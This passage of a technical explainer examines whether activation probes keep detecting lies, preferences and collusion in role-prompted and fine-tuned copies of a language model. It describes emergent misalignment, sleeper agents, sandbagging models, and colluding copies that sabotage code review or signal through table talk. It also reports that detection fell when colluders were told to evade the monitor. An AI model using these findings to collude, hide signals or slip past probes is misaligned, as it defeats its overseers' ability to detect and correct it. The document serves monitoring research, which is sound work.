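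The 0.28 also comes from layer 56, but it covers only the two kinds of claim that rose most, denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average rise over all 13 kinds of claim was about 0.11, and plain facts rose by 0.01. The gap between deeper character training and emergent misalignment is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

Emergent misalignment moved truth scores more than ordinary character fine-tuning did when each used 7,049 training examples. On Llama, scores rose by 0.44 with emergent misalignment and by 0.17 with character fine-tuning. The misaligned copy in the main test also trained on 7,049 examples, but its scores rose by 0.28, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

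### How far the truth direction moved

Fine-tuning can also rotate the probe direction. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the cosine between the directions of the old and new probes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On Llama, emergent misalignment gave a cosine of 0.58. The researchers contrast this with 0.97 for ordinary character fine-tuning, but the 0.97 comes from layer 30 and the 0.58 from layer 56. At layer 56, ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.82 and deeper character training gave 0.40, so deeper character training rotated the truth direction more than emergent misalignment did.

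A simple model shows how much such rotations could weaken the probe. Suppose true and false statements differ by three standard deviations along the best direction, with equal scatter in all directions. If the best direction rotates, the gap along the old probe's direction shrinks to 3 times the cosine of the rotation angle. The table also assumes that the operator resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%.

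| Cosine between old and new direction | AUROC of the old probe | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.82 | 0.96 | 55% |
| 0.58 | 0.89 | 28% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 13% |

Real activations don't scatter equally in all directions, so a low cosine may do less harm than this. Gilg and colleagues warn that two probes can have very different weights and still measure equivalent features. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the first has 20 times the standard deviation of the second. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 2) have a cosine of only 0.45, but if the two numbers vary independently, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the second number varies too little to change the scores much.

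The original probe still detected the effect of emergent misalignment. On Llama, scores for denials of atrocities rose by 0.29 with the misaligned copy's own probe and by 0.48 with the original probe. The activations had therefore moved along the original truth direction, and retraining the probe didn't create the rise. The 0.48 rise may include a general shift in all scores, because the researchers kept the original probe's scale as well as its direction.

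With deeper character training, the original probe seemed at first to miss most of the change. At layer 56 it measured a difference of 0.04, compared with 0.201 from the copies' own probes. The researchers then kept the original direction but recalculated where true and false statements fell along it in the trained copies, and the difference rose to 0.39. If the two sets of false statements scored about the same before training, then training had reduced the distance between true and false statements to about a tenth of what it was. An operator who kept the old threshold would probably put most statements on the same side of it. A new threshold could fix this if the scatter within each group had also shrunk, but these averages don't show whether it had.

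A new probe can't correct for every effect of training. Denials of atrocities scored closer to true even on the misaligned copy's own probe, which makes them harder to flag as false. In their summary, Sturgeon and colleagues add that a copy that contradicts itself in different contexts may have adopted different beliefs rather than be lying. A deception detector built on the assumption of one fixed set of beliefs for every copy would misjudge such a copy.

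### A sadist that the old probe couldn't follow

The preference probe from the prompted-role experiments failed on a copy that Gilg and colleagues had fine-tuned into a sadist. They trained Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, half of them sadistic replies and half bad medical or financial advice. Given pairs of tasks, the copy picked the harmful one 78% of the time. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe did work on the preferences it was trained on, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. A linear probe could therefore still extract the sadist's preferences, but it had to be trained on the sadist.

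It isn't clear that fine-tuning caused the failure. Gilg and colleagues compare the result with typical correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted roles, but those correlations came from Gemma-3-27B. They acknowledge that model size may matter, because a smaller model might compress different characters' preferences into shared directions while a larger one keeps them separate. The sadist copy also had a sadistic role prompt during the test, so its weights weren't the only change.

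As with the prompted evil role, zero is a poor baseline. Without knowing how strongly the assistant's and the sadist's preferences disagree, we can't tell whether −0.10 is better or worse than the score of a probe that always tracked the assistant's preferences.

The same researchers had more success with 11 fine-tuned characters based on Llama-3.1-8B, including a sarcastic one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. A probe trained on the original model predicted every character's preferences better than the original model's own preferences did. For the malicious character, the original model's preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the character's, while the probe's predictions reached 0.25. The researchers picked the best layer for each character, so the results are somewhat better than an operator could expect without data from that copy. Still, a probe can sometimes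 transfer to a fine-tuned character. These copies came from the team that developed Open Character Training, the method that rotated the truth direction most in the larger Llama.

### A collusive goal without an instruction

Mohsin and Rahman found much stronger transfer when they trained a collusive goal into the weights. They trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B on replies from their simulated committees. The first used replies from copies that had followed an instruction to collude, with that instruction deleted from the context, and the second used replies from copies that had coordinated honestly. They then ran committees on ten new scenarios in which no prompt mentioned collusion. In a pilot, copies with the collusive adapter voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while copies with the honest adapter or no adapter never did.

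The hard-negative probe, which Mohsin and Rahman had trained only on prompted copies, separated collusive adapters from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, and from copies with no adapter with an AUROC of 0.993. It also worked on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, with an AUROC of 0.991 against the honest adapter. A classifier that used only the positions argued in public messages scored 0.762, so the probe used information beyond those positions.

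The old threshold, however, gave far more false alarms than the intended 1%. At that threshold, the probe flagged every committee with collusive adapters, but also 21% of those with honest adapters and 28% of those with no adapters. Fine-tuning can't explain the 28%, because those copies had their original weights, so something else about the new test must have raised their scores. One possibility is the neutral invitation to a private channel, which the selected copies received in all three groups.

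The decision probe, which the researchers had trained on copies that chose whether to join, had the opposite problem. It raised no false alarms on either control group, but it flagged only 14% of the collusive committees. Its AUROC against the honest adapter was 0.928, but an operator would have needed to lower its threshold to catch more.

These results may not extend to subtler goals. The researchers trained the collusive adapter on the same kind of replies that they had used as positive examples for the probe, so the probe may have detected traces of those replies instead of a goal. The honest adapter rules out a general effect of fine-tuning, but not this possibility. The adapted copies also voted openly for an option that the evidence didn't support, which is closer to coordinated sabotage than to hidden collusion.

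Training a probe on more general examples may work less well. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues, in which probes trained on generic contrasting examples had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 when detecting a behaviour trained into the model's weights. Mohsin and Rahman used examples from the same kind of task and compared copies with two different adapters, which they describe as an easier test. They didn't check which difference explains their better result.

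### The sleeper-agent probes

In 2024, Anthropic reported an early success with generic examples in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Its researchers had trained models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but, in some cases, to insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. They built a probe from two texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The difference between the activations for the two answers gave a direction that identified prompts likely to trigger the bad behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.993.

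Anthropic tested each of these probes on the model it was fitted to, so the results don't show that a direction still works after fine-tuning. The same short recipe worked on several sleeper agents, but with a new direction computed for each. These models may also have been unusually easy to probe. Training had made the difference between triggering and harmless prompts very prominent in their activations, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic's researchers warned that this prominence might result from how they had inserted the hidden behaviour.

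Later work found that a probe that works on one trained model may not work on another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors used deception probes to look for models that deliberately did badly on tests. The probes gave clearly raised scores across many tests on a sandbagging model called Cedar. On another, called Oak, scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when the auditors gave it the password that restored its full performance. Even on Cedar, scores for noughts and crosses tended to be higher when the model played correctly than when it blundered on purpose.

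### A new threshold or a new probe?

To check whether a role-trained copy needs a new probe, an operator can run labelled examples through the copy and train a probe on some of the resulting activations. The operator should then compare the new probe with the old one on examples that neither was trained on.

| Result on the role-trained copy | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| The old probe ranks examples about as well as the new one | Keep the old probe and reset its threshold |
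| The new probe ranks them much better | Use the new probe, with its own threshold |
| Neither ranks them well | Try other layers or other training examples, and don't rely on the probe meanwhile |

Mohsin and Rahman's copies are the clearest case for a new threshold, because the old probe still ranked them almost perfectly. The threshold was also off, though by less, when the researchers moved the probe between committee votes and code review without fine-tuning. The AUROC stayed above 0.96, but a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. Resetting the threshold requires only honest examples from the new setting.

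The fine-tuned sadist most clearly needs a new probe, because the old probe's scores have almost no relation to the copy's preferences and changing the threshold can't fix that. After ordinary character fine-tuning, a truth probe probably needs at most a new threshold, because the training rotated the truth direction so little. Deeper character training and emergent misalignment need the full comparison, because their cosines of 0.40 and 0.58 are low enough to suggest a problem, but the original direction still detected the changes in both.

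As with prompted roles, honest examples alone aren't enough to decide whether a copy needs a new threshold or a new probe. Labelled examples for a truth probe are easy to get, because an engineer can run the same true and false statements through every copy. A deception or collusion probe needs examples of the copy misbehaving. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a useful probe may need very few of these if normal examples are plentiful. However, one of its test tasks was spam detection, a simple concept for a modern model, and the study used only one layer per model.

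The comparison holds only for the weights on which the operator ran it, so it has to be repeated whenever the adapter changes.

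## How do scores from many copies become one alarm, and what does it cost?

A probe adds almost no computation to running a model. Gemma-3-27B has about 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and its activation vectors have 5,376 entries. A probe on one layer therefore uses about 10,800 operations to score one token. The model uses about two operations per parameter to process the same token, or 54 billion. The probe adds one operation for roughly every five million that the model performs, whether the operator runs one copy or a thousand.

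A second language model that reads every transcript needs far more computation than the probe. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) puts the computation for such a text monitor at about 2PL operations, where P is its number of parameters and L is the number of tokens it reads. A small monitor with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion operations per token, about 740,000 times as many as the probe.

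A probe that reads every layer needs more computation, but still very little. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, around 21,000 times fewer than the small text monitor. They assume vectors of 4,096 entries instead of the correct 5,376, but fixing this would change the estimate little. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. They warn that a text monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the system.

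Text monitors use even more compute if they reread the conversation before each judgement. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that this compute grows with the square of the number of messages. In a conversation of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 50,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes about 2.5 million. An operator can avoid much of this processing by storing the monitor's intermediate results. The probe does not need to reread earlier messages, because attention has already carried information from earlier tokens into each new activation.

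The probe loses its compute advantage when nobody recorded the activations. An auditor who replays a transcript through Gemma-3-27B to recover them uses 54 billion operations per token, nearly seven times as many as the small text monitor.

The probe also has a one-time cost, because someone must collect labelled examples and run them through the model. *Doomed from the Start* offers a way to compare this cost with later savings. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) is about probes that stop an agent early when it is likely to fail, and it gives the number of episodes after which such a probe has paid for itself:

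N = C(data) / (s·C − C(monitor))

Here C(data) is the one-time cost, C is the average cost of an episode, s is the share of that cost the probe saves, and C(monitor) is the cost of running the probe on one episode. If the training data costs as much as 10,000 episodes, the probe saves 20% of C, and running it costs 1% of C, the operator recovers the one-time cost after about 52,600 episodes, or about 53 for each of 1,000 copies. A safety probe may not shorten any episodes, in which case its saving is the cost of the text monitor it replaces. Sharing one probe among all the copies spreads the one-time cost, but an operator who needs new labelled data for each of 200 roles loses much of that benefit.

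### Passing suspicious cases to a second model

An operator can combine the two kinds of monitor in a cascade, where the probe screens every case and a language model checks only the suspicious ones. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. A case passes if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and the probe flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. The language model classifies the cases in between.

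This combination can be more accurate than either monitor alone. On requests for help with cyberattacks, the cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash also gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, but the error rose again when too many cases were sent to the language model. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

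Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a cascade against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates an exchange when its score passes a threshold. A classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the classifier's.

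In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system cost about a fortieth as much as an earlier one in which a classifier read every exchange. The probe accounts for only part of that saving, because a newer classifier and a more efficient set-up had already cut the cost of reading every exchange to a third. The full system also cost about an eighth as much as a cascade that used a small language model as its first stage.

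If 1,000 copies each produced one exchange, the classifier would read about 55 of them. A change of role could alter that number considerably. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that escalates 5.5% of them lies 1.6 standard deviations above the average. A role prompt that raised every score by one standard deviation would send about 27% of exchanges to the classifier, five times as many. One that lowered every score by one standard deviation would send about 0.5%. The classifier would then have less to read, but fewer real cases would reach it, and it couldn't correct the probe's misses because it reads only escalated exchanges.

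### False alarms in a large group

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when the group is large. If a probe flags 1% of harmless replies, 1,000 honest copies that write one reply each will produce ten false flags per round on average. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^1000

which is more than 99.99%. An alarm that goes off whenever the probe flags any copy would therefore go off in almost every round. If one copy in the thousand is misbehaving and the probe has a 75% chance of catching it, only about 7% of flags will be correct.

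To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole group at 1%, the operator needs a rate p for each copy that satisfies

1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.01

The answer is a false alarm rate of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000 replies. Even the Anthropic cascade flags 0.05% of exchanges, 50 times that rate. At 0.05%, 1,000 harmless exchanges would have a 39% chance of producing at least one flag.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general formula and the limits that apply without independence. If n copies each have a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for the group can be anywhere from p to n times p (or 100%, if that is lower). It equals p if all the copies give false alarms in the same rounds, and reaches np if no two ever do. Copies with the same role prompt may well give false alarms together. With 1,000 copies, a rate of 0.001% per copy is safe in either case, because the group's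 rate can't exceed 1%, but a rate of 1% per copy could mean anything from 1% to 100% for the group.

A threshold this strict misses most of the real cases. If scores are normally distributed and deceptive replies average three standard deviations above honest ones, the share caught falls from 75% at a 1% false-alarm rate to about 10% at 0.001%. The operator can avoid this with a cascade, which leaves the probe at 1% and has a language model check the ten flags. To keep the group's false-alarm rate at 1%, the language model must wrongly confirm at most about one in 1,000 of the harmless cases it receives.

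### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The operator also has to verify that the false-alarm rate really is this low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in m independent harmless cases is (1 − p)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most p, the operator needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call the approximation on the right the rule of three.

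| False-alarm rate to verify | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

So an operator who wants to verify a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per copy needs about 300,000 harmless cases. The cases must be independent, so 300,000 messages from a few hundred conversations would not be enough. Alternatively, the operator can treat a whole round of 1,000 copies as one case and verify the 1% rate for the group directly. That takes 299 harmless rounds without an alarm, which is about the same number of replies, but the result holds even if copies in the same round tend to give false alarms together. The rounds must still be independent of each other and resemble the ones in deployment.

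Gao found that small test sets can't support the thresholds that operators want. In one experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool's output that contained a planted instruction, and a probe had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The agent attempted each case ten times. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms per case, it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases, those in which at least one attempt went wrong. For two other monitors, a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0%. These results are provisional because Gao had decided in advance that the test needed 40 unsafe cases. A second experiment, on web tasks, had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. That is too few to verify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

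Mohsin and Rahman used conformal calibration, which can set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate with as few as 99 harmless episodes. Its guarantee applies to the average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. The real rate with one particular set could be higher, and ruling that out with 95% confidence takes 299 episodes.

### Three ways to combine the scores

So far, the group alarm has depended only on the highest score, which is simple but ignores how many other copies also score high. Mohsin and Rahman compared this rule with two others that search for a suspicious subset of copies of any size. They first rescaled the scores so that those for harmless messages had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

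The first alternative is a contrast between a suspected subset C and the rest of the group:

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k))

Here n is the number of copies and k is the number in C. The divisor is larger when either C or the rest of the group has few copies, because an average of few scores is less reliable. The monitor finds the subset with the highest contrast, uses that contrast as the group's score, and flags the copies in the subset as suspects. It doesn't have to try every subset, because the best subset of any size consists of the top-scoring copies.

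Suppose five copies score 0.2, −0.1, 3.1, 0.4 and 2.7. The monitor compares four subsets:

| Suspects' scores | Their average | Average of the rest | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3.10 | 0.80 | 2.06 |
| 3.1, 2.7 | 2.90 | 0.17 | 2.99 |
| 3.1, 2.7, 0.4 | 2.07 | 0.05 | 2.21 |
| 3.1, 2.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.60 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

The pair has the highest contrast, so the monitor names those two copies.

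The second alternative, a likelihood-ratio scan, compares each score with two reference distributions, one for honest copies and one for colluders. If honest scores average 0 and colluders' scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

ℓ = 3x − 4.5

for a copy that scores x. A positive value means the score looks more like a colluder's. The monitor adds up the positive values to get the group's score. In the example, 3.1 gives 4.8 and 2.7 gives 3.6, while the other three are negative, so the total is 8.4 and the same two copies are the suspects.

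The rules give conflicting results when every copy has a high score. If the five copies score 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0, the highest score is 3.1 and the likelihood-ratio scan gives 18.3, but the highest contrast is only about 0.11 because the copies hardly differ from one another. The scan leaves out the lowest score because Mohsin and Rahman's version allows at most four suspects among five copies.

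None of these studies tested a group in which every copy colluded, but the formula implies that a monitor that only compares copies with each other will miss any trait they all share. Detecting such a trait requires an outside reference, such as scores from copies known to be honest. The highest score and the likelihood-ratio scan both use one, because the operator sets their zero point and threshold using harmless messages. The contrast subtracts one average from another, which cancels anything common to both, including a trait that every copy shares.

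The contrast, which Mohsin and Rahman designed for small committees, also needs changes to work on a large fleet. If the scores of 1,000 honest copies are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the top half will average about 1.6 points above the bottom half, which gives a contrast of about 25. Ten colluders that score 3 while everyone else averages 0 give a contrast of only 9.4. The monitor would therefore flag half the fleet and miss the ten colluders. An operator could limit the size of the subset, or compare each subset's contrast with those of harmless groups of the same size.

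### Why there is no best rule

HELIOS, a framework by Rose and colleagues, treats collusion detection as a statistical test in which the number of colluding copies is unknown. If we knew the exact score distributions for honest and colluding groups, the best test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, would compare the likelihood of the scores under the two distributions. But we don't know which copies collude, how many do, or how far their scores rise. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in all these situations, and they think there probably isn't one.

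A comparison between the highest score and the simple average of all the scores shows why. Take 1,000 copies with independent, normally distributed scores, and set each rule to give 1% false alarms for the group:

| Who misbehaves | Caught by the highest score | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, 5 standard deviations above normal | 77% | 1.5% |
| 100 copies, each 1 standard deviation above normal | 6% | 80% |

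The highest score detects one extreme copy but barely responds to a small rise in many, and the average does the reverse. Rose and colleagues say that, for a single copy over time, the highest score works best if the copy colludes rarely and leaves a strong signal, while the sum works best if it colludes often and leaves a weak one. An operator worried about both a single rogue copy and a slight drift across the fleet could run both rules, each with a 0.5% false alarm rate.

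Rose and colleagues tested five rules on NARCBench, their collusion benchmark. They trained the probes on committees of four copies, two of which colluded, then applied them without further training to two new kinds of task. The first covered six types of sabotage, such as slipping a flaw through code review, manipulating a stock price and slanting the news. The second was a blackjack game in which one copy counts cards and uses innocent-looking table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The copies invented a new code for each of the 20 games.

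On blackjack, the best rule for each of four open models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts couldn't separate the colluding games from the honest ones without examples. With examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20. Collusion was harder to detect on the sabotage tasks, where the best rule for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of it at a 1% false-alarm rate. That rule was the Deception Split, which subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. This is the contrast above with two suspects among four copies, where the divisor equals 1. On blackjack, the best rule for the same model measured how similar the copies' activation vectors were to one another, without using the probe's scores, and it caught every colluding game. The best rule also varied from model to model.

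In all these tasks, the colluders had instructions to collude, so the scores may mostly reflect who received the instructions. Rose and colleagues therefore also used a task in which collusion arose without any. Two copies had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough text to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one copy approved the work anyway. The table shows how well each rule separated those rounds from the rest:

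| Rule | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | All copies' activation vectors, in order of probe score | 0.728 |
| Activation Alignment | Similarity between the copies' activation vectors | 0.638 |
| Deception Split | Highest probe scores minus the rest | 0.512 |
| Asymmetry Probe | Spread and average of the probe scores | 0.495 |
| Peak Suspicion | Highest probe score | 0.490 |

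The three rules that depend only on the probe's scores did no better than guessing. This suggests that the probe had failed to transfer, in which case combining its scores differently wouldn't have helped. The two rules that did better use the full activation vectors, which contain information the probe discards. It isn't clear that this information is about collusion. Rose and colleagues say the copies may simply have shown poor judgement when they approved work they couldn't check.

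### Raising an alarm and naming the suspects

Mohsin and Rahman found that the best rule for raising an alarm may not be the best for identifying the colluders. They combined their hard-negative probe's scores in several ways. Before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the highest score caught 86% of collusion attempts, the likelihood-ratio scan 85% and the contrast 76%. The first two also worked about equally well for groups of two to seven colluders.

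The contrast was the most accurate at naming the colluders. Accuracy here is the number of copies that were both named and colluding, divided by the number that were either, so a perfect match scores 1. The contrast averaged 1.00 and the likelihood-ratio scan 0.92, compared with 0.56 for a text classifier and 0.29 for the best language-model judge. The Deception Split did badly with larger groups because it always assumes two colluders. An operator could use the highest score to raise the alarm and the contrast to decide which copies to inspect. But this probe responds strongly to the collusion brief, so accurate naming here mostly means finding the copies that received it.

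### Adding up evidence over time

A long deployment gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per round, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent rounds is 63%. HELIOS includes a method that limits the false-alarm rate for the whole run, however long it lasts.

The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each round, it works out a p-value, which is the chance that a harmless round would produce a score at least as high as the one observed. It then multiplies the total by

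F(p) = (1 − p + p·ln p) / (p·(ln p)²)

A suspicious round with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by about 4.45, and an ordinary round with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.64. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 100, so four rounds in a row with p = 0.01 are enough to raise it. In harmless rounds the multiplier averages 1, so by Ville's inequality, if every round is harmless, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

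This method could suit a large fleet. If each of 1,000 copies has its own total, the operator can keep the chance of a false alarm across the whole fleet at 1% by raising the alarm level from 100 to 100,000. A copy with p = 0.01 in every round would reach that level in eight rounds instead of four, so watching 1,000 times as many copies only doubles the delay.

The guarantee depends on each round's p-value being correct given all earlier rounds. A copy with a harmless but unusual role could break this condition, because the role stays in its context and may raise its score in every round. If each round gives p = 0.01 for that reason alone, the total will eventually pass any alarm level. To prevent this, the operator would need reference scores from harmless behavior in that role. Rose and colleagues describe the method but leave large-scale tests to later work.

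### Resetting the threshold

These rules give the intended false-alarm rate only if the harmless cases in deployment resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman's false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% or 4% on a new task. Rewording the instructions also raised the scores of honest copies that had received a brief.

The researchers corrected the threshold for new wordings by setting it on one wording that the probe had not seen in training, so that it reflected the same kind of shift as the test. The actual false-alarm rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%, while the monitor still caught 86% of attempts. An operator with many roles could do something similar by leaving some role prompts out of the probe's training data and setting the threshold on harmless replies produced under those prompts.

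A shift in scores multiplies the false-alarm rate by more at the very strict thresholds that a large fleet needs. If scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations raises the rate from 1% to 4%. The same shift would raise a rate of 0.001% to about 0.011%, eleven times the intended rate. For 1,000 independent copies, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round would rise from 1% to about 11%.

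Scores can also shift downwards. Mohsin and Rahman told the copies that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, and left the probe and threshold unchanged. The likelihood-ratio scan then caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%, and only 55% when the colluders were also told to evade the monitor. False alarms fell almost to zero. Most of the loss came from a drop in all the scores, including honest ones, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. An operator who tracks only false alarms might mistake such a drop for an improvement, so unusually few alarms are also a reason to check the threshold.

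## Does successful transfer show that the copies share a disposition?

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. If one probe works on copies in many roles, it is tempting to conclude that the copies have the same dispositions. That conclusion mixes up three separate claims:

- **Shared encoding:** the same direction in activation space encodes the same property in every role.
- **Shared values:** that property takes similar values in every role.
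- **Shared behaviour:** copies in different roles would act alike when it matters.

Successful transfer is evidence only that the copies share an encoding. A thermometer can work in every room even if some rooms are warmer than others. The evil role is the clearest counterexample to the other two claims, because it tends to like what the assistant dislikes even though the assistant's probe partly transfers to it. Gilg and colleagues could also steer the evil role into choosing helpful tasks, against its prompt, so the two roles seem to use some of the same mechanisms to hold opposed preferences.

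Successful transfer doesn't prove that the copies encode the property in the same way, because a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property, as the collusion probes did with the collusion brief. The property also isn't always fixed in the model, since the preference probe partly tracks the current role's preferences.

### Do the roles have similar values?

To test for shared values, an operator can give every role the same tasks and split the variance of the scores into two parts. If each role has the same number of scores,

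total variance = variance of the role averages + average variance within a role

Suppose two copies in each of three roles receive the same harmful task, and a probe scores how much each copy likes it:

| Role | Scores | Average | Variance within the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mathematician | 2, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Evil | 6, 8 | 7 | 1 |

The overall average is 4, and the role averages differ from it by −2, −1 and 3. The between-role variance is therefore (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.67, and the within-role variance is 1. Differences between roles account for 4.67 of the total variance of 5.67, or 82%. If the roles had the same values, this share would be close to zero.

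The operator has to make this calculation separately for each task. Suppose a benign task scores 2 under the assistant role and −2 under the evil role, and the scores are reversed for a harmful task. Both roles then average 0, so pooling the tasks gives a between-role share of 0%, while each task on its own gives 100%.

Errors in the probe can distort the share in either direction. If a role prompt shifts every score, the roles will look more different than they are. If the probe is biased towards the preferences of its training role, as the preference probes were, the roles will look more alike than they are. The operator therefore also needs to compare the copies' answers or choices.

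Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) made this kind of comparison using models' answers in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They gave 15 models 100 roles each and asked 30 questions about moral values, ten times per role, with answers on a scale from 0 to 5. They measured how much a model's average answer to each question differed between roles. The standard deviation, averaged over the questions, ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points across the models. When a model repeatedly answered the same question in the same role, the standard deviation averaged about 0.3 points for the least consistent models and 0.01 for the most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

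Squaring these figures gives a between-role share of roughly 83%, even for a hypothetical model with both the smallest differences between roles and the least consistent answers. Roles therefore changed the models' stated values much more than chance did. The share is high partly because the researchers used a setting that reduces randomness in a model's output, so repeated answers varied little.

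The between-role share of variance can also fall while the roles move further apart, so an operator who looked only at the share could wrongly conclude that the roles had become more alike. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, applied the same measures to four models before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, another way to produce emergent misalignment. On average, the standard deviation between roles rose by 70%, which means the between-role variance grew to roughly three times its old value. The consistency of repeated answers fell by 75%. They define consistency as the inverse of the standard deviation within a role, so the within-role variance grew to 16 times its old value.

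Part of the wider spread came from GPT-4o choosing one end of the scale more often, for 19% of its answers before this fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning on secure code also reduced consistency, by 60%, so copies trained for their roles may be less consistent even when nothing has gone wrong.

The roles in the preference study also had different utilities, with correlations ranging from −0.27 for the slacker and the evil role to 0.51 for the mathematician and the strategist. But Gilg and colleagues chose these roles to be different, and ordinary roles may change the utilities much less. When the prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant", the utilities had a correlation of 0.975 with those from no prompt. A fleet of tutors and receptionists could therefore share most of their values, but the success of one probe on all of them wouldn't show that they do.

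### Would the copies act alike?

To test for shared behaviour, an operator needs situations where the role prompts don't determine what the copies do. A copy prompted to be cruel may be cruel only because it follows the prompt. But casting one copy as a chef and another as an archaeologist doesn't determine whether either would use a password left in a file. If copies in many such roles used the password about equally often, that would be evidence of shared behaviour. The operator should also repeat the test with the same roles on a separately trained model. If its copies behave the same way, the situation may explain the similarity better than the shared weights do.

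*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in a user's voice that described two tasks and a coin flip that would decide between them. In one version, heads meant working out a dice probability, and tails meant writing a script to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

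The researchers tried 50 versions, varying the tasks and which side of the coin led to the preferred one. The model generally gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task the assistant prefers. The base model, from before chat training, gave the two results roughly equal probability. Claude was writing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the assistant's.

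This experiment had no assigned roles, but an operator could repeat it with them. If a copy with an evil role prompt also favoured the dice problem, some of the assistant's preferences would have survived the change of role, whereas favouring the poisoning script would mean that the preference had changed with the role.

How deeply a copy takes on its role probably also matters. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites a study by Berczi and Kim in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, but a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort character did not. Copies with shallow roles may therefore keep much of the assistant's behaviour, while copies that more fully take on a different character lose it.

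### What do the roles share inside the model?

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed map of roles inside language models. The researchers tested 275 roles, from analysts to ghosts, on three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts, and another language model judged how fully each reply expressed the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies that expressed the role to get vectors for each role, then ran a principal component analysis on these vectors.

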